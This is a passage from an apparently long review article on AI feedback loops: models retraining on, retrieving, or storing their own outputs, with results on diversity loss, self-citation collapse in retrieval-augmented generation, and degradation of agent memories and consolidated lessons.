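| 90% from Phi-2 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| 50% from SmolLM2 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 50% from Qwen3 | 0.2 ahead in both runs, probably more |
| 25% human text, 37.5% from Phi-2 | 1.5 (one run) |
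| 50% human text, 25% from Phi-2 | 2.4 (one run) |

Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models ended up no closer to its texts than with equal shares. In the two runs with a 90% share, delay accounted for 72% and 64% of the extra difference from the baseline, and departure from the route accounted for the rest. With a 50% share, each accounted for about half.

Liu and Han suggest that a model that dominates the pool slows change in the other models when it changes slowly itself, because it keeps filling the pool with text from an earlier stage. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, its texts changed less than half as much as in the baseline. When Qwen3 wrote half the pool, it changed about as fast as usual, and the other models did not slow down.

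Every generation started again from the original models, so a supplier's influence could not build up in the weights. If the models had kept training from one generation to the next, a supplier might have pulled the others toward its style. Some results also depend on the choice of embeddings. One set showed the eight models' texts becoming more alike, but another showed almost no change.

### Fresh data, restarts and selection for variety

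Human text slowed the drift in these experiments without changing its direction much. Briesch and colleagues had found a similar limit in their 2023 experiment with logical expressions. They compared several ways of building the training set and measured diversity by the average edit distance between expressions:

| Training set | Loss of diversity after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs | 100% |
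| Fixed size, with 25% new outputs each generation | 100% |
| Fixed size, with 10% new outputs each generation | 68% |
| Equal parts original data and outputs from each generation | 30% |
| Everything kept, with at most 1% fresh data in each addition | about 36% |
| Everything kept, with 10% fresh data in each addition | 22% |
| Everything kept, with 25% fresh data in each addition | about 11% |

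Keeping old data helped far more than adding 1% fresh data, which made almost no difference. Sampling drift is probably too weak to explain the losses in the archives that kept everything. The sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours common expressions, is a more likely cause.

Chance still affected the outcome when no old data remained. Briesch and colleagues ran the loop five times from equal numbers of True and False expressions. Within ten generations, one run was producing only True expressions and another only False ones. A third moved slowly toward True, and two stayed balanced.

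Restarting from the original weights can preserve skills that the loop doesn't train. When Singh and colleagues trained models on APPS, restarting gave similar accuracy on APPS to continuing from the latest model, but much better results on HumanEval, a separate coding test. In *Break Step*, restarting made no clear difference to StableLM-2-1.6B when each prompt had its own seed. It also didn't prevent the fast loss under a replayed seed, because the model relearned the repeated phrases from the training texts.

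A stricter acceptance step can also help. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers in three ways and kept only the answers that passed all three checks. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the generation-verification gap was 3.7 percentage points with all three checks, compared with 2.5 with the best single check. They tested only one round of selection, so it is unclear whether the advantage would last or whether the stricter check would reject more of the rare correct answers.

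The experiments offer limited guidance for applying these remedies. Briesch and colleagues ran 50 generations, but with a tiny model. Experiments with larger models ran for far fewer generations, mostly on problems with a single right answer. The online shop has no such answer to check a product description against, and its archive could grow for years.

Selecting for variety addresses the narrowing more directly. *DIVE* (2025) compares an ordinary self-improvement loop with a version that chooses its training examples partly for their diversity. The second version produced more varied outputs in every round and on all six measures, and the gap grew over time. The outputs of both versions could still have become less varied than they were at the start, even as the gap grew.

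## Experiments that let a model retrieve its own texts

A loop can also run through the prompt, without retraining. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question, puts the best matches into the prompt, and has a language model answer from them, usually with citations. Chatbots with web search work this way, and so does the shop's assistant when it looks up five approved descriptions. The loop arises when the collection includes texts the model wrote earlier.

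In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Druck and Smith simulated this loop 1,528 times, using 1,019 questions of two kinds. Entity questions ask the model to compare named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and editorial questions ask for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They left out questions with a single correct answer, because identical answers to those are not a concern.

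### Three ways to feed answers back

Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question in January 2026. A round then had three steps:

1. The model answered the question ten times from the same references.
2. It expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer.
3. The articles became available as references for the next round.

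In the Replace All design, new articles replaced every reference in each of ten rounds. In Replace One, a new article replaced one original page in each of twenty rounds. The Search design ran for thirty rounds. Each round added one article to a pool that kept all the original pages, and software searched this pool for the ten most relevant passages. Search is the most realistic of the three because a new article can influence an answer only if the search selects its passages over those from the original pages.

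For entity questions, a round counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same items. For editorial questions, GPT-5.2 compared ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers, and the round counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 classified all ten pairs as paraphrases. By these definitions, about 8% of the simulations were collapsed in the first round, before the model's input included any of its own articles, and 79.6% were collapsed at the end.

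| Design and model | Entity questions collapsed, start → end | Editorial questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |

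The editorial results are noisier. Replace All and Replace One work the same way in the first round, so the difference between 30% and 21% in that round is due to chance.

The Search simulations with GPT-5.2 make up more than half of the total. To save money, Druck and Smith stopped each of these early if all its sampled pairs were paraphrases for four rounds in a row. This may have raised the final rate slightly, because a stopped simulation could not diverge again.

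### One question, round by round

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video website.) GPT-5.2 started with six web pages and gave ten different answers. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. The model then turned one answer into an article, the article replaced one of the six pages, and the process repeated.

By the fifth round, all ten answers named the same streamers. Every answer included xQc, and none included Ninja, whom the first answers had often mentioned. The ten answers continued to match in this way until the end of the simulation.

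When Druck and Smith ran this question nine times, different streamers survived each time. Much of the outcome seems to depend on chance, as it does in small archives that copy themselves. Across the entity questions, even among items that every first-round answer named, about 7–10% were missing by the end. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more items collapsed less often, but these correlations were modest.

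A single article can be enough to cause collapse. In Replace One with GPT-5.2 Chat, the first replacement raised the share of collapsed entity questions from about 3% to 22.8%. In Replace All, where all the references were by then the model's own articles, the share was 28.7%, only six more of the 101 questions. If all references had equal influence, a single article among five to ten should have had a much smaller effect.

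### Why one article has so much influence

Druck and Smith compared citation rates for different kinds of references in the second round of Replace One, using an AI detector to classify the original pages. The model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.9%. AI authorship in general made little difference, since the rate was 9.4% for original pages classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for those classified as human-written.

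GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The model's own articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question, so better quality might explain the difference in citation rates. Druck and Smith then compared only references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. In this group, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for the 118 original pages.

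They also fitted a linear regression that adjusted for all eight quality scores. Being self-authored still added 26 percentage points to a reference's citation rate (95% confidence interval 23 to 29), while being AI-generated but not self-authored added nothing. The unadjusted gap between self-authored and human-written references was 31.5 points, so the scores account for only a small part of it.

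These comparisons do not establish that the model favours its own writing as such. A self-authored article differs from the other references in that it is written in the model's style, reaches a conclusion the model tends to reach anyway, and answers this exact question completely, using material compiled from the other references. A new answer can cite it for almost every point, whereas a page about one streamer supports only a small part of the answer. Scores on a five-point scale capture this difference only roughly.

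Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate style from content. They suggest adding an article that gives a different answer, or testing whether one model also cites another model's articles too often. If another model's articles had the same effect, self-preference would be an unlikely explanation.

An older experiment suggests that how a text is written may matter more than who wrote it. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 two passages and asked which one they had relied on for their answer. Neither model clearly preferred its own passages when these were paraphrases of human text, although both had favoured their own text when rating quality.

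The result changed when the models wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, as the model in *RAG Collapse* does. GPT-3.5 chose these passages 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on another. Llama 2 chose them only 38% and 57% of the time, so the effect doesn't hold for every model. This part of the experiment used only 100 passages, and both models are now far out of date.

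The model may also amplify what most references share. In Druck and Smith's data, items generally appeared in more answers than references, and the effect levelled off once about five of the ten references mentioned an item. This would favour common items no matter who wrote the references. If the next article repeats those items, their advantage grows, much as a leading colour gains more than its share in an urn with squared weights.

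In the Search design, the software also retrieved passages from the model's own articles more often than expected from their share of the pool. Druck and Smith suggest, but did not test, that these passages resemble the question more closely. In preliminary tests, splitting the documents into larger passages made collapse faster and more likely. This fits the idea that a complete, direct answer has an advantage, since a larger passage can hold more of the answer.

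### What the simulations leave out

Druck and Smith ran a control in which no new articles entered the references. The answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict, so asking the same question repeatedly does not by itself cause collapse. But they did not run a control in which new articles came from outside the loop.

This omission matters most in the Search design. If the pool starts with ten pages and gains 29 articles by the model, the model has written about three quarters of it by the last round. On the web, other people would have published articles in the meantime. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models search and RAG mathematically, including fresh human answers and selection for quality, but it does not test whether either would have prevented collapse here.

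The instruction to expand an answer without changing it also makes the feedback loop stronger than usual, because nearly everything an answer recommends reaches the next round of the simulations. A human author might check the recommendations, add a favourite or disagree with them.

GPT-5.2 was the judge for most measurements, and versions of the same model wrote most of the answers, so its judgements of paraphrase and quality could share the generator's biases. This is less of a concern for the narrowing itself, because the number of distinct words, which can be counted without a judge, also fell.

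Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm whose customers have an obvious interest in whether a single article can change what chatbots recommend. They released their raw data, so others can check the analysis, but other groups have had little time to repeat an experiment from late August 2026. The paper lists possible remedies, including filtering out AI-generated pages and making search results more varied, but tests none of them.

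### Search can get worse while answers stay as accurate

Two years earlier, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) had studied a similar loop with factual questions. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four datasets and began with a collection of human-written texts. Five language models wrote a short document answering each question, and the researchers added these documents to the collection. In later rounds, the models read the top five search results before writing new documents, which were also added whether or not they were correct.

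The first batch of documents generally improved the search results. With BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82% on one dataset. Over the next nine rounds, this share, averaged across the search methods, fell by 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another, but the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

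Search success can fall while the models' accuracy stays the same. Suppose the models answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the top five search results include a correct document for those 60 questions and for 20 of the other 40. The search then succeeds on 80% of the questions. As the models add more documents with their wrong answers, these push the correct document out of the top five for 15 of those 20 questions. Search success falls to 65%, but the models still answer 60% correctly because they were already getting those 15 questions wrong.

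Chen, He and colleagues found that by the tenth round, the search results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost never did for the others. Fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. The system had lost the documents it could have used to correct its errors, a harm that a test of answer accuracy alone would have missed.

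After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This was partly because the models added five documents per question each round, which gave them about 50 for each question by then, enough to fill all 50 places. The experiment shows that search methods rank model-written documents highly, but a web with fewer of them would change more slowly.

In a further test, Chen, He and colleagues switched to larger models as the rounds progressed, but retrieval still declined. On one dataset, answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, while the share of questions with a correct answer in the top 20 results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%. The share of human-written text in the top five results fell from 77.7% to 5.8%.

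Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, also found that accuracy stayed stable as reliance on AI text grew. They added up to 20 AI-written articles to ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. With all 20 added, AI articles made up two thirds of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% throughout the experiment.

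The AI articles contained a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the web pages, so a good search method should rank them higher. The result therefore doesn't show an unfair preference for AI text. Yu and colleagues measured who wrote the results but not how much the results differed in content. Because the articles came from the original pages rather than from the system's answers, the experiment isolates the effect of search from the rest of the loop.

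### Several models with one shared database

A shared archive can also make different models more alike. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three open models from American, Chinese and French companies answer one question about the future of Bitcoin. The database started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the database and wrote 40 one-sentence answers, one of which was added to the database.

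At the start, one model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while another mentioned companies such as PayPal and Tesla that were adopting cryptocurrency. After 60 rounds, all three gave almost the same sentence about growing adoption, regulation, market volatility and security. A combined embedding-based measure of the distances between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

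Wang and colleagues support the result with a proof for a simple statistical model, in which each generator draws from the same set of clusters but in different proportions. They prove that these proportions become the same in all the generators. Each generator could still produce varied outputs after this happens, so only the experiment is evidence that the outputs of each language model become narrower.

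The experiment covers one question and has no comparison in which people wrote the new posts, so the result could also be due to sample size. Each model read ten posts at the start but about 100 near the end, and large random samples from the same database resemble each other more than small ones do. The models' prompts would have become more alike even with human posts. Software that picks the most relevant posts, as ordinary RAG does, might make the prompts even more similar.

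### Filters and approval before storage

None of these loops had an approval step beyond publication and retrieval. In Replace One, Druck and Smith chose an article at random. An editor who checked quality might not have prevented the collapse, because the model's articles scored as well as the original pages on accuracy and better on most other qualities. Rejecting near-duplicates would help later on, but the first article can cause much of the damage, and the archive has no earlier article for it to duplicate.

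An approval step could also make the outcome more predictable. If an editor always favoured answers that included xQc, xQc would probably survive in most runs instead of depending on chance. To preserve variety, the editor would have to judge each article by what it adds to the archive, for example by approving those that name streamers the others omit. This remedy is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

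Chen, He and colleagues tested two filters on search results. One used an AI detector to remove model-written documents. After ten rounds, human text still made up more than 30% of the top five results on one dataset. However, answer accuracy fell on all four datasets, in one case by over 14%, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human texts. The other filter replaced documents whose wording was too similar to the rest of the top five. It maintained or improved accuracy but kept little human text in the results. Both filters slowed the decline of human text but did not stop it.

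A filter can catch errors without protecting variety. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with articles in which a model had replaced facts with plausible falsehoods. Under BM25, these articles filled 19% to 24% of the top ten search results once they made up at least half the pool. Almost none reached the top ten when a language model ranked the results. But the polished AI articles took over under the same language model just as they did under BM25.

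An acceptance step can also use information from outside the loop. The system in *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) uses questions with known answers to find where retrieval helps, condenses the useful evidence into short texts, and adds these to the collection. This improved results by an average of 2.14% across six benchmarks. The paper warns that invented details could still enter the collection and resurface later, and the system has no way to delete entries or resolve contradictions.

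Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, tested an acceptance step for a model's own answers. It stores an answer only if the retrieved documents support its sentences sufficiently, its citations refer to documents that the system actually retrieved, and it isn't too similar to anything in the archive. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and 500 questions from each of four datasets, with three repetitions:

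| What the system stored | Documents added | Questions with a close match in the archive | Citation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20.3% | 58.3% |
| Every answer | 500 | 70.5% | 16.8% |
| Only answers that passed the checks | 140 | 40.6% | 33.0% |

The citation score combines the share of an answer's citations that are correct with the share of all correct citations that the answer includes. The checks roughly doubled this score compared with storing every answer, but the system that stored nothing still scored much higher. Chinthala calls the approach safe, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

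The rise in close matches is also hard to interpret. An old answer can closely resemble a new question and still be wrong, and the results omit answer accuracy. The system that stored everything added 500 documents per dataset, although only 400 questions were meant for training. If it also stored answers to the test questions, its rate of close matches is too high. Chinthala did not measure whether the answers became more alike and left long-term drift to future work.

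## Experiments with agents that reuse records of their own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often have a memory that lets them draw on earlier work without retraining. In its simplest form, this memory is an archive of past tasks, each with a record of what the agent did. Every new task then goes through the same cycle:

1. Software finds the stored tasks that most resemble the new one.
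2. It puts their records into the prompt as examples.
3. The agent carries out the new task.
4. An acceptance step decides whether the new record enters the archive.

Most tasks in these experiments have outcomes that a program can check. The experiments therefore show fairly clearly whether a memory makes an agent more or less successful, but they provide less evidence about the variety of the agent's work.

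### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran this cycle with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent writes code to answer questions about patients' health records and is given four earlier examples per task. Another plans a car's path over the next few seconds and is given one. The third identifies attacks on internet-connected devices and is given three. The archives started with 180 records for the driving agent and 100 for each of the others.

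The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

In a more convincing test with the driving agent, the researchers retrieved the same records as before but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the records had been harming its work. The gap between the versions with original and corrected paths grew over time, both when every new record entered the archive and when a model chose which records to keep. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation, meaning that the agent copies a mistake from an old record and its new record passes the mistake on.

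They compared four rules for what enters the archive. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully:

| What enters the archive | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every record | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Records that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

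Xiong and colleagues describe the last rule as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing outputs with known answers. Real reviewers would make mistakes, so human review would probably produce worse results.

On the driving tasks, the agent performed worse when the model filtered new records than when no records were added. The model approved about 980 new records, but the agent succeeded on only about 740 of the 2,000 tasks, so at least 24% of the approved records were failures that the agent could copy in later tasks. As in the theory of repeated selection, errors that the evaluator misses enter the archive with correct work.

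The share of errors isn't the only thing that matters. By the same calculation, at least 58% of the records that the health-records agent's filter approved had wrong answers, yet accuracy was almost twice as high as with the fixed archive. One possible reason is that code that gives a wrong answer can still show how to query the database. The driving agent, by contrast, saw only one example and had to produce the same kind of path itself, so a bad path was probably more harmful.

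### Deleting records

Deleting records can also improve an archive. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that removes records the software has rarely or never retrieved in recent tasks. When the acceptance step checked outputs against known answers, the rule reduced the health-records archive from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy.

Another rule considers how useful each record has been. Once the software has retrieved a record at least five times, the rule deletes it if the tasks that used it went badly on average. The effect depended on who judged the outcomes:

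| Evaluator and rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers, delete unhelpful records | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model, delete unhelpful records | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

When the same model decides which records to add and which to delete, its errors can damage the archive at both steps. A model that mistakes bad work for good can approve a harmful record and later conclude that the record is helping. It can also delete good records.

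When the answers were known, deleting records helped even though most records in the archive were already correct. Xiong and colleagues found that many of the deleted records came from tasks that looked similar to the new ones but led to quite different outputs. A correct record can be a poor example if the tasks are only superficially similar.

Applying both rules to the health-records agent left only 248 records and raised accuracy to 42.9%, slightly above the best result with either rule alone. A larger archive is therefore not necessarily better, even when a reliable evaluator has checked every record.

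### Rewriting records into lessons

Many memory systems have a model turn records into general lessons, then revise those lessons as new tasks arrive. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this consolidation and study what happens when a model does it repeatedly.

Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test that requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers then supplied correct solutions to the puzzles and had a model write lessons from them. In one version, the model processed all the solutions together, while in the other it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly.

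With lessons from the joint pass, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its main text gives it as the success rate, which agrees with the plotted result.) Since all the solutions were correct, errors in the agent's past work can't explain the decline.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory:

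| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The perfect coverage without memory partly reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles. If a model solves a puzzle 10% of the time, it has a 35% chance of failing all of its next ten attempts. Some loss of coverage would therefore be likely even if the lessons had no effect. The choice of puzzles doesn't explain the fall in average success between the first and tenth rounds, because both figures come from runs with lessons.

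After one round, average success had barely changed, but the agent never solved 11 of the puzzles. On the other 22, it must have succeeded about 83% of the time. This resembles the retraining experiments in which single attempts became more reliable while coverage fell, although the 22 puzzles may have been easier.

Lessons often helped at first. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks, scores peaked after about 20 update steps and then declined. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one method succeeded on 64% of tasks with lessons from eight examples but only 20% with lessons from 128, the same as without a memory. Someone who evaluated the memory after only a few updates would have thought it worked well.

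More capable agents did not avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries, and tested it with four models:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

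The paper's summary of these results wrongly states that every model fell to or below its score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight percentage points above its score without memory. Part of each model's decline from its peak could be chance, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. But the choice of peak can't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below their scores without memory.

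### What goes wrong during the updates

To find the cause of the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same examples in the same order but varied what it could see and do when it updated the memory:

| During each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model sees the old lessons and may rewrite them | 43.2% |
| It sees the old lessons but may only add new ones | 50.0% |
| It may add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
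| It may only add lessons and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that rewriting is the most damaging single part of the process. Restricting the model to adding lessons improved accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and also hiding the old lessons improved it by another 20. Old lessons seem to affect how the model interprets new examples, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes even if the original entry stays unchanged.

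A model loses some information the first time it summarises a record. Even lessons written without seeing the old ones led to lower accuracy than the raw records. In case studies, the researchers found lessons that combined different types of puzzle, left out the conditions under which a method works, or described particular examples instead of the method behind them. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to click "Next" repeatedly when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

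Whether raw records work better than lessons depends on the task. In the household simulation ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with all the raw records in its prompt, and 58% to 85% with lessons, depending on which of four methods produced them. Raw records also beat all four methods with the two other models. Results were mixed in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66% of those tasks with all the raw records and 74% with lessons from the best method.

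When an agent could choose between keeping records, deleting them and turning them into lessons, it mostly kept the records. It generally solved more puzzles with this choice than when it had to write lessons in every round. An agent that could only keep or delete records did at least as well as one that could also write lessons. But raw records take up more space than lessons, and an agent that runs for years can't put its whole history into each prompt.

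### How a deleted rule can return

A deleted lesson can come back through error reproduction, which Wang and colleagues describe. Suppose the shop's assistant follows a stored rule to leave out product sizes, and writes fifty descriptions before someone deletes the rule. A model that later looks for patterns in those descriptions may conclude that good ones don't mention sizes, and store the rule again.

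In error propagation, by contrast, the agent directly reuses a faulty record or rule. To rule this out, the shop would need to know which rules were in the prompt when the assistant wrote each description. It could then exclude the affected descriptions and any later rules that a model derived from them.

Wang and colleagues propose storing records and outcomes but not lessons drawn from them. For each task, their system retrieves past records and either uses them directly or has a model write guidance. The guidance can describe useful actions from successful runs, outline a general plan, or warn about mistakes from failed runs. The system chooses between these options based on how well they worked on similar tasks, and deletes the guidance after the task.

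They tested this design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open models. Each memory went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and the agents then attempted separate test tasks. These were the final averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records of runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% |
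| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |

A basic agent without memory averaged about 41%, so all four memories helped overall. The advantage of temporary guidance over records alone must come from the guidance itself or from how the system chooses what kind to write. It can't come from discarding lessons, since neither system stored any.

A more direct test compared two versions that both wrote guidance for the current task. One discarded it afterwards, and the other stored it for later tasks:

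| Model and benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four cases, each based on three runs. This is good evidence that storing it did harm, at least for these models and tasks. It doesn't prove that the agents reproduced errors, because an agent could also have failed by following stored guidance directly.

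To test whether agents reproduce errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where the agent had retrieved it than on tasks where it hadn't. They then examined rules that a model had derived from earlier runs. In most of the six settings, a derived rule was more likely to be flagged if a flagged rule had been in the prompt during one of the runs it came from. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

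Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose heating food is the hardest task in ALFWorld. An agent retrieves rules about heating mainly when it has to heat something, so its success rate with those rules is low even if they are correct. New rules derived from heating tasks would be flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence an association. They also don't have the group sizes and haven't checked the totals against the original logs.

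A smaller experiment measured the immediate effect of correct and incorrect rules on 30 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. It therefore completed about five more tasks with correct rules and only about one fewer with incorrect ones. With so few tasks, the drop could easily be chance, and the experiment didn't track the rules' effects in later rounds.

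### Testing a lesson before storing it

Some lessons are worth keeping, so another approach is to test each one first. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, require a lesson to specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what should happen as a result. Their system then compares the agent's performance with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks:

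- eight tasks on which the lesson should help
- sixteen counterexamples, chosen to expose a lesson that is too general
- sixteen tasks that the agent can already solve

The system stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 3 percentage points, fails on at most 5% of the counterexamples, and lowers the average score on the third set by at most 1 point. If a lesson helps but applies too broadly, the system can narrow the lesson's conditions and retest it once.

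In one run, 104 of 380 proposed lessons passed all the tests. Another 101 helped enough on their target tasks but failed elsewhere, on average on 22.8% of the counterexamples. An acceptance step that checked only for improvement on the target tasks would have stored those 101 too.

When Tang and colleagues removed the counterexamples, the share of harmful updates among stored lessons rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Success fell to 36.7% when a language model judged the lessons instead of programs that check outcomes. As in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, an unreliable evaluator weakened the safeguard.

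The rate of harmful updates varied by type of task, from 1.9% on school maths problems to 13.1% on questions about long conversations. It was above the overall figure of 3.6% on ten of the fourteen benchmarks, so that figure may understate the risk in many settings.

Sixteen counterexamples also provide limited protection against rare failures. If each counts once, a single failure gives a failure rate of 6.25%, which exceeds the 5% limit, so a lesson has to pass all sixteen. A lesson that would fail in 10% of such situations still has a 19% chance of passing them all. Among hundreds of proposed lessons, some harmful ones will probably get through.

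The tests can also require many extra runs. The system proposes up to three lessons after a task, so running all forty test tasks once with and once without each lesson can add up to 240 runs. The system also needs a program that can recognise success. For the shop, this program could check whether a description includes the size, but not whether it is interesting or makes customers want the product.

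### Personas stuck in familiar patterns

Li studied AI characters, for which there is no success to measure. A model generates events in a character's life, and the system uses those events when it generates the next ones. This can lead to a failure Li calls self-locking, in which new events sound plausible and are freshly worded, but the character keeps returning to the same places, relationships and unresolved decisions.

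Li attributes this to models' tendency to choose familiar routines and to the stored history in each prompt, which makes more of the same seem appropriate. Deleting all of that history wouldn't be a useful remedy, because a character needs some of it to remain recognisable.

In one test, eight models each generated five events a day for 40 simulated days. Li measured how often the characters repeated categories of action within a moving five-day window. Average repetition was between 95.2% and 97.6%, and all eight models exceeded 90% by day 11. When Li grouped the same events into broader themes, repetition was between 79.0% and 88.0%. In a separate test with one model, a higher sampling temperature changed how often different actions occurred but didn't add new kinds of action.

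The percentages for actions are hard to interpret without knowing how much repetition is normal. If a character chose at random among ten equally common categories, any given category would appear at least once in 25 events, or five days, about 93% of the time. High repetition could therefore result partly from broad categories, and real people also have routines. Diaries from real people, scored the same way, would provide a better standard.

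Li's comparison of two versions of the Latrix system avoids this problem because both used the same character, model and measure. The version designed to increase variety produced 103 themes in 40 days, compared with 55 for the other. This supports the claim that a system's design can reduce self-locking. Latrix's method is secret, though, so others can't find out which change made the difference.

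Even when a character's stored history accurately records everything the system generated, it can lead the system to keep repeating the same themes for that character.

### Which records are safest to keep

In these experiments, the safest thing to store is the original record of a run together with an outcome that a reliable outside check has confirmed. Raw records alone aren't enough, since the health-records and driving agents that stored everything they did performed worse than those that stored nothing new.

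Failed runs can still be useful if the archive labels them as failures and the software doesn't present them as examples to follow. Otherwise, the agent may repeat them. Wang and colleagues used failed runs to write warnings about what to avoid, and deleting every failure would lose this information.

Lessons from past runs can also improve an agent's performance. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had a model extract strategies, ways to recover from errors and more efficient methods from past runs. Each lesson kept a link to the run it came from. On new AppWorld tasks, the memory raised one measure of completion by up to 14.3 percentage points, and by 28.5 points on complex tasks. The links let an operator check a suspicious lesson against its source, but they don't prevent mistakes.

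A lesson that looks sound may still reduce an agent's success in a particular system. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new lessons for a WebShop agent. With a lesson-only memory, storing only the approved lessons raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added approved lessons to their system with temporary guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. They report no measure of uncertainty for these results, but the contrast is a reason to test lessons in the system that will use them.

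For the shop, the safest archive would contain the original approved descriptions, the editor's decisions, and a list of the examples and rules used in each prompt. A model could draw temporary guidance from these records or write new lessons from the originals instead of repeatedly revising old ones. The shop should also track how varied the descriptions are, because an assistant that closely follows approved examples can keep passing the editor's check while exploring fewer alternatives.

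## Search programs that build on archives of scored solutions

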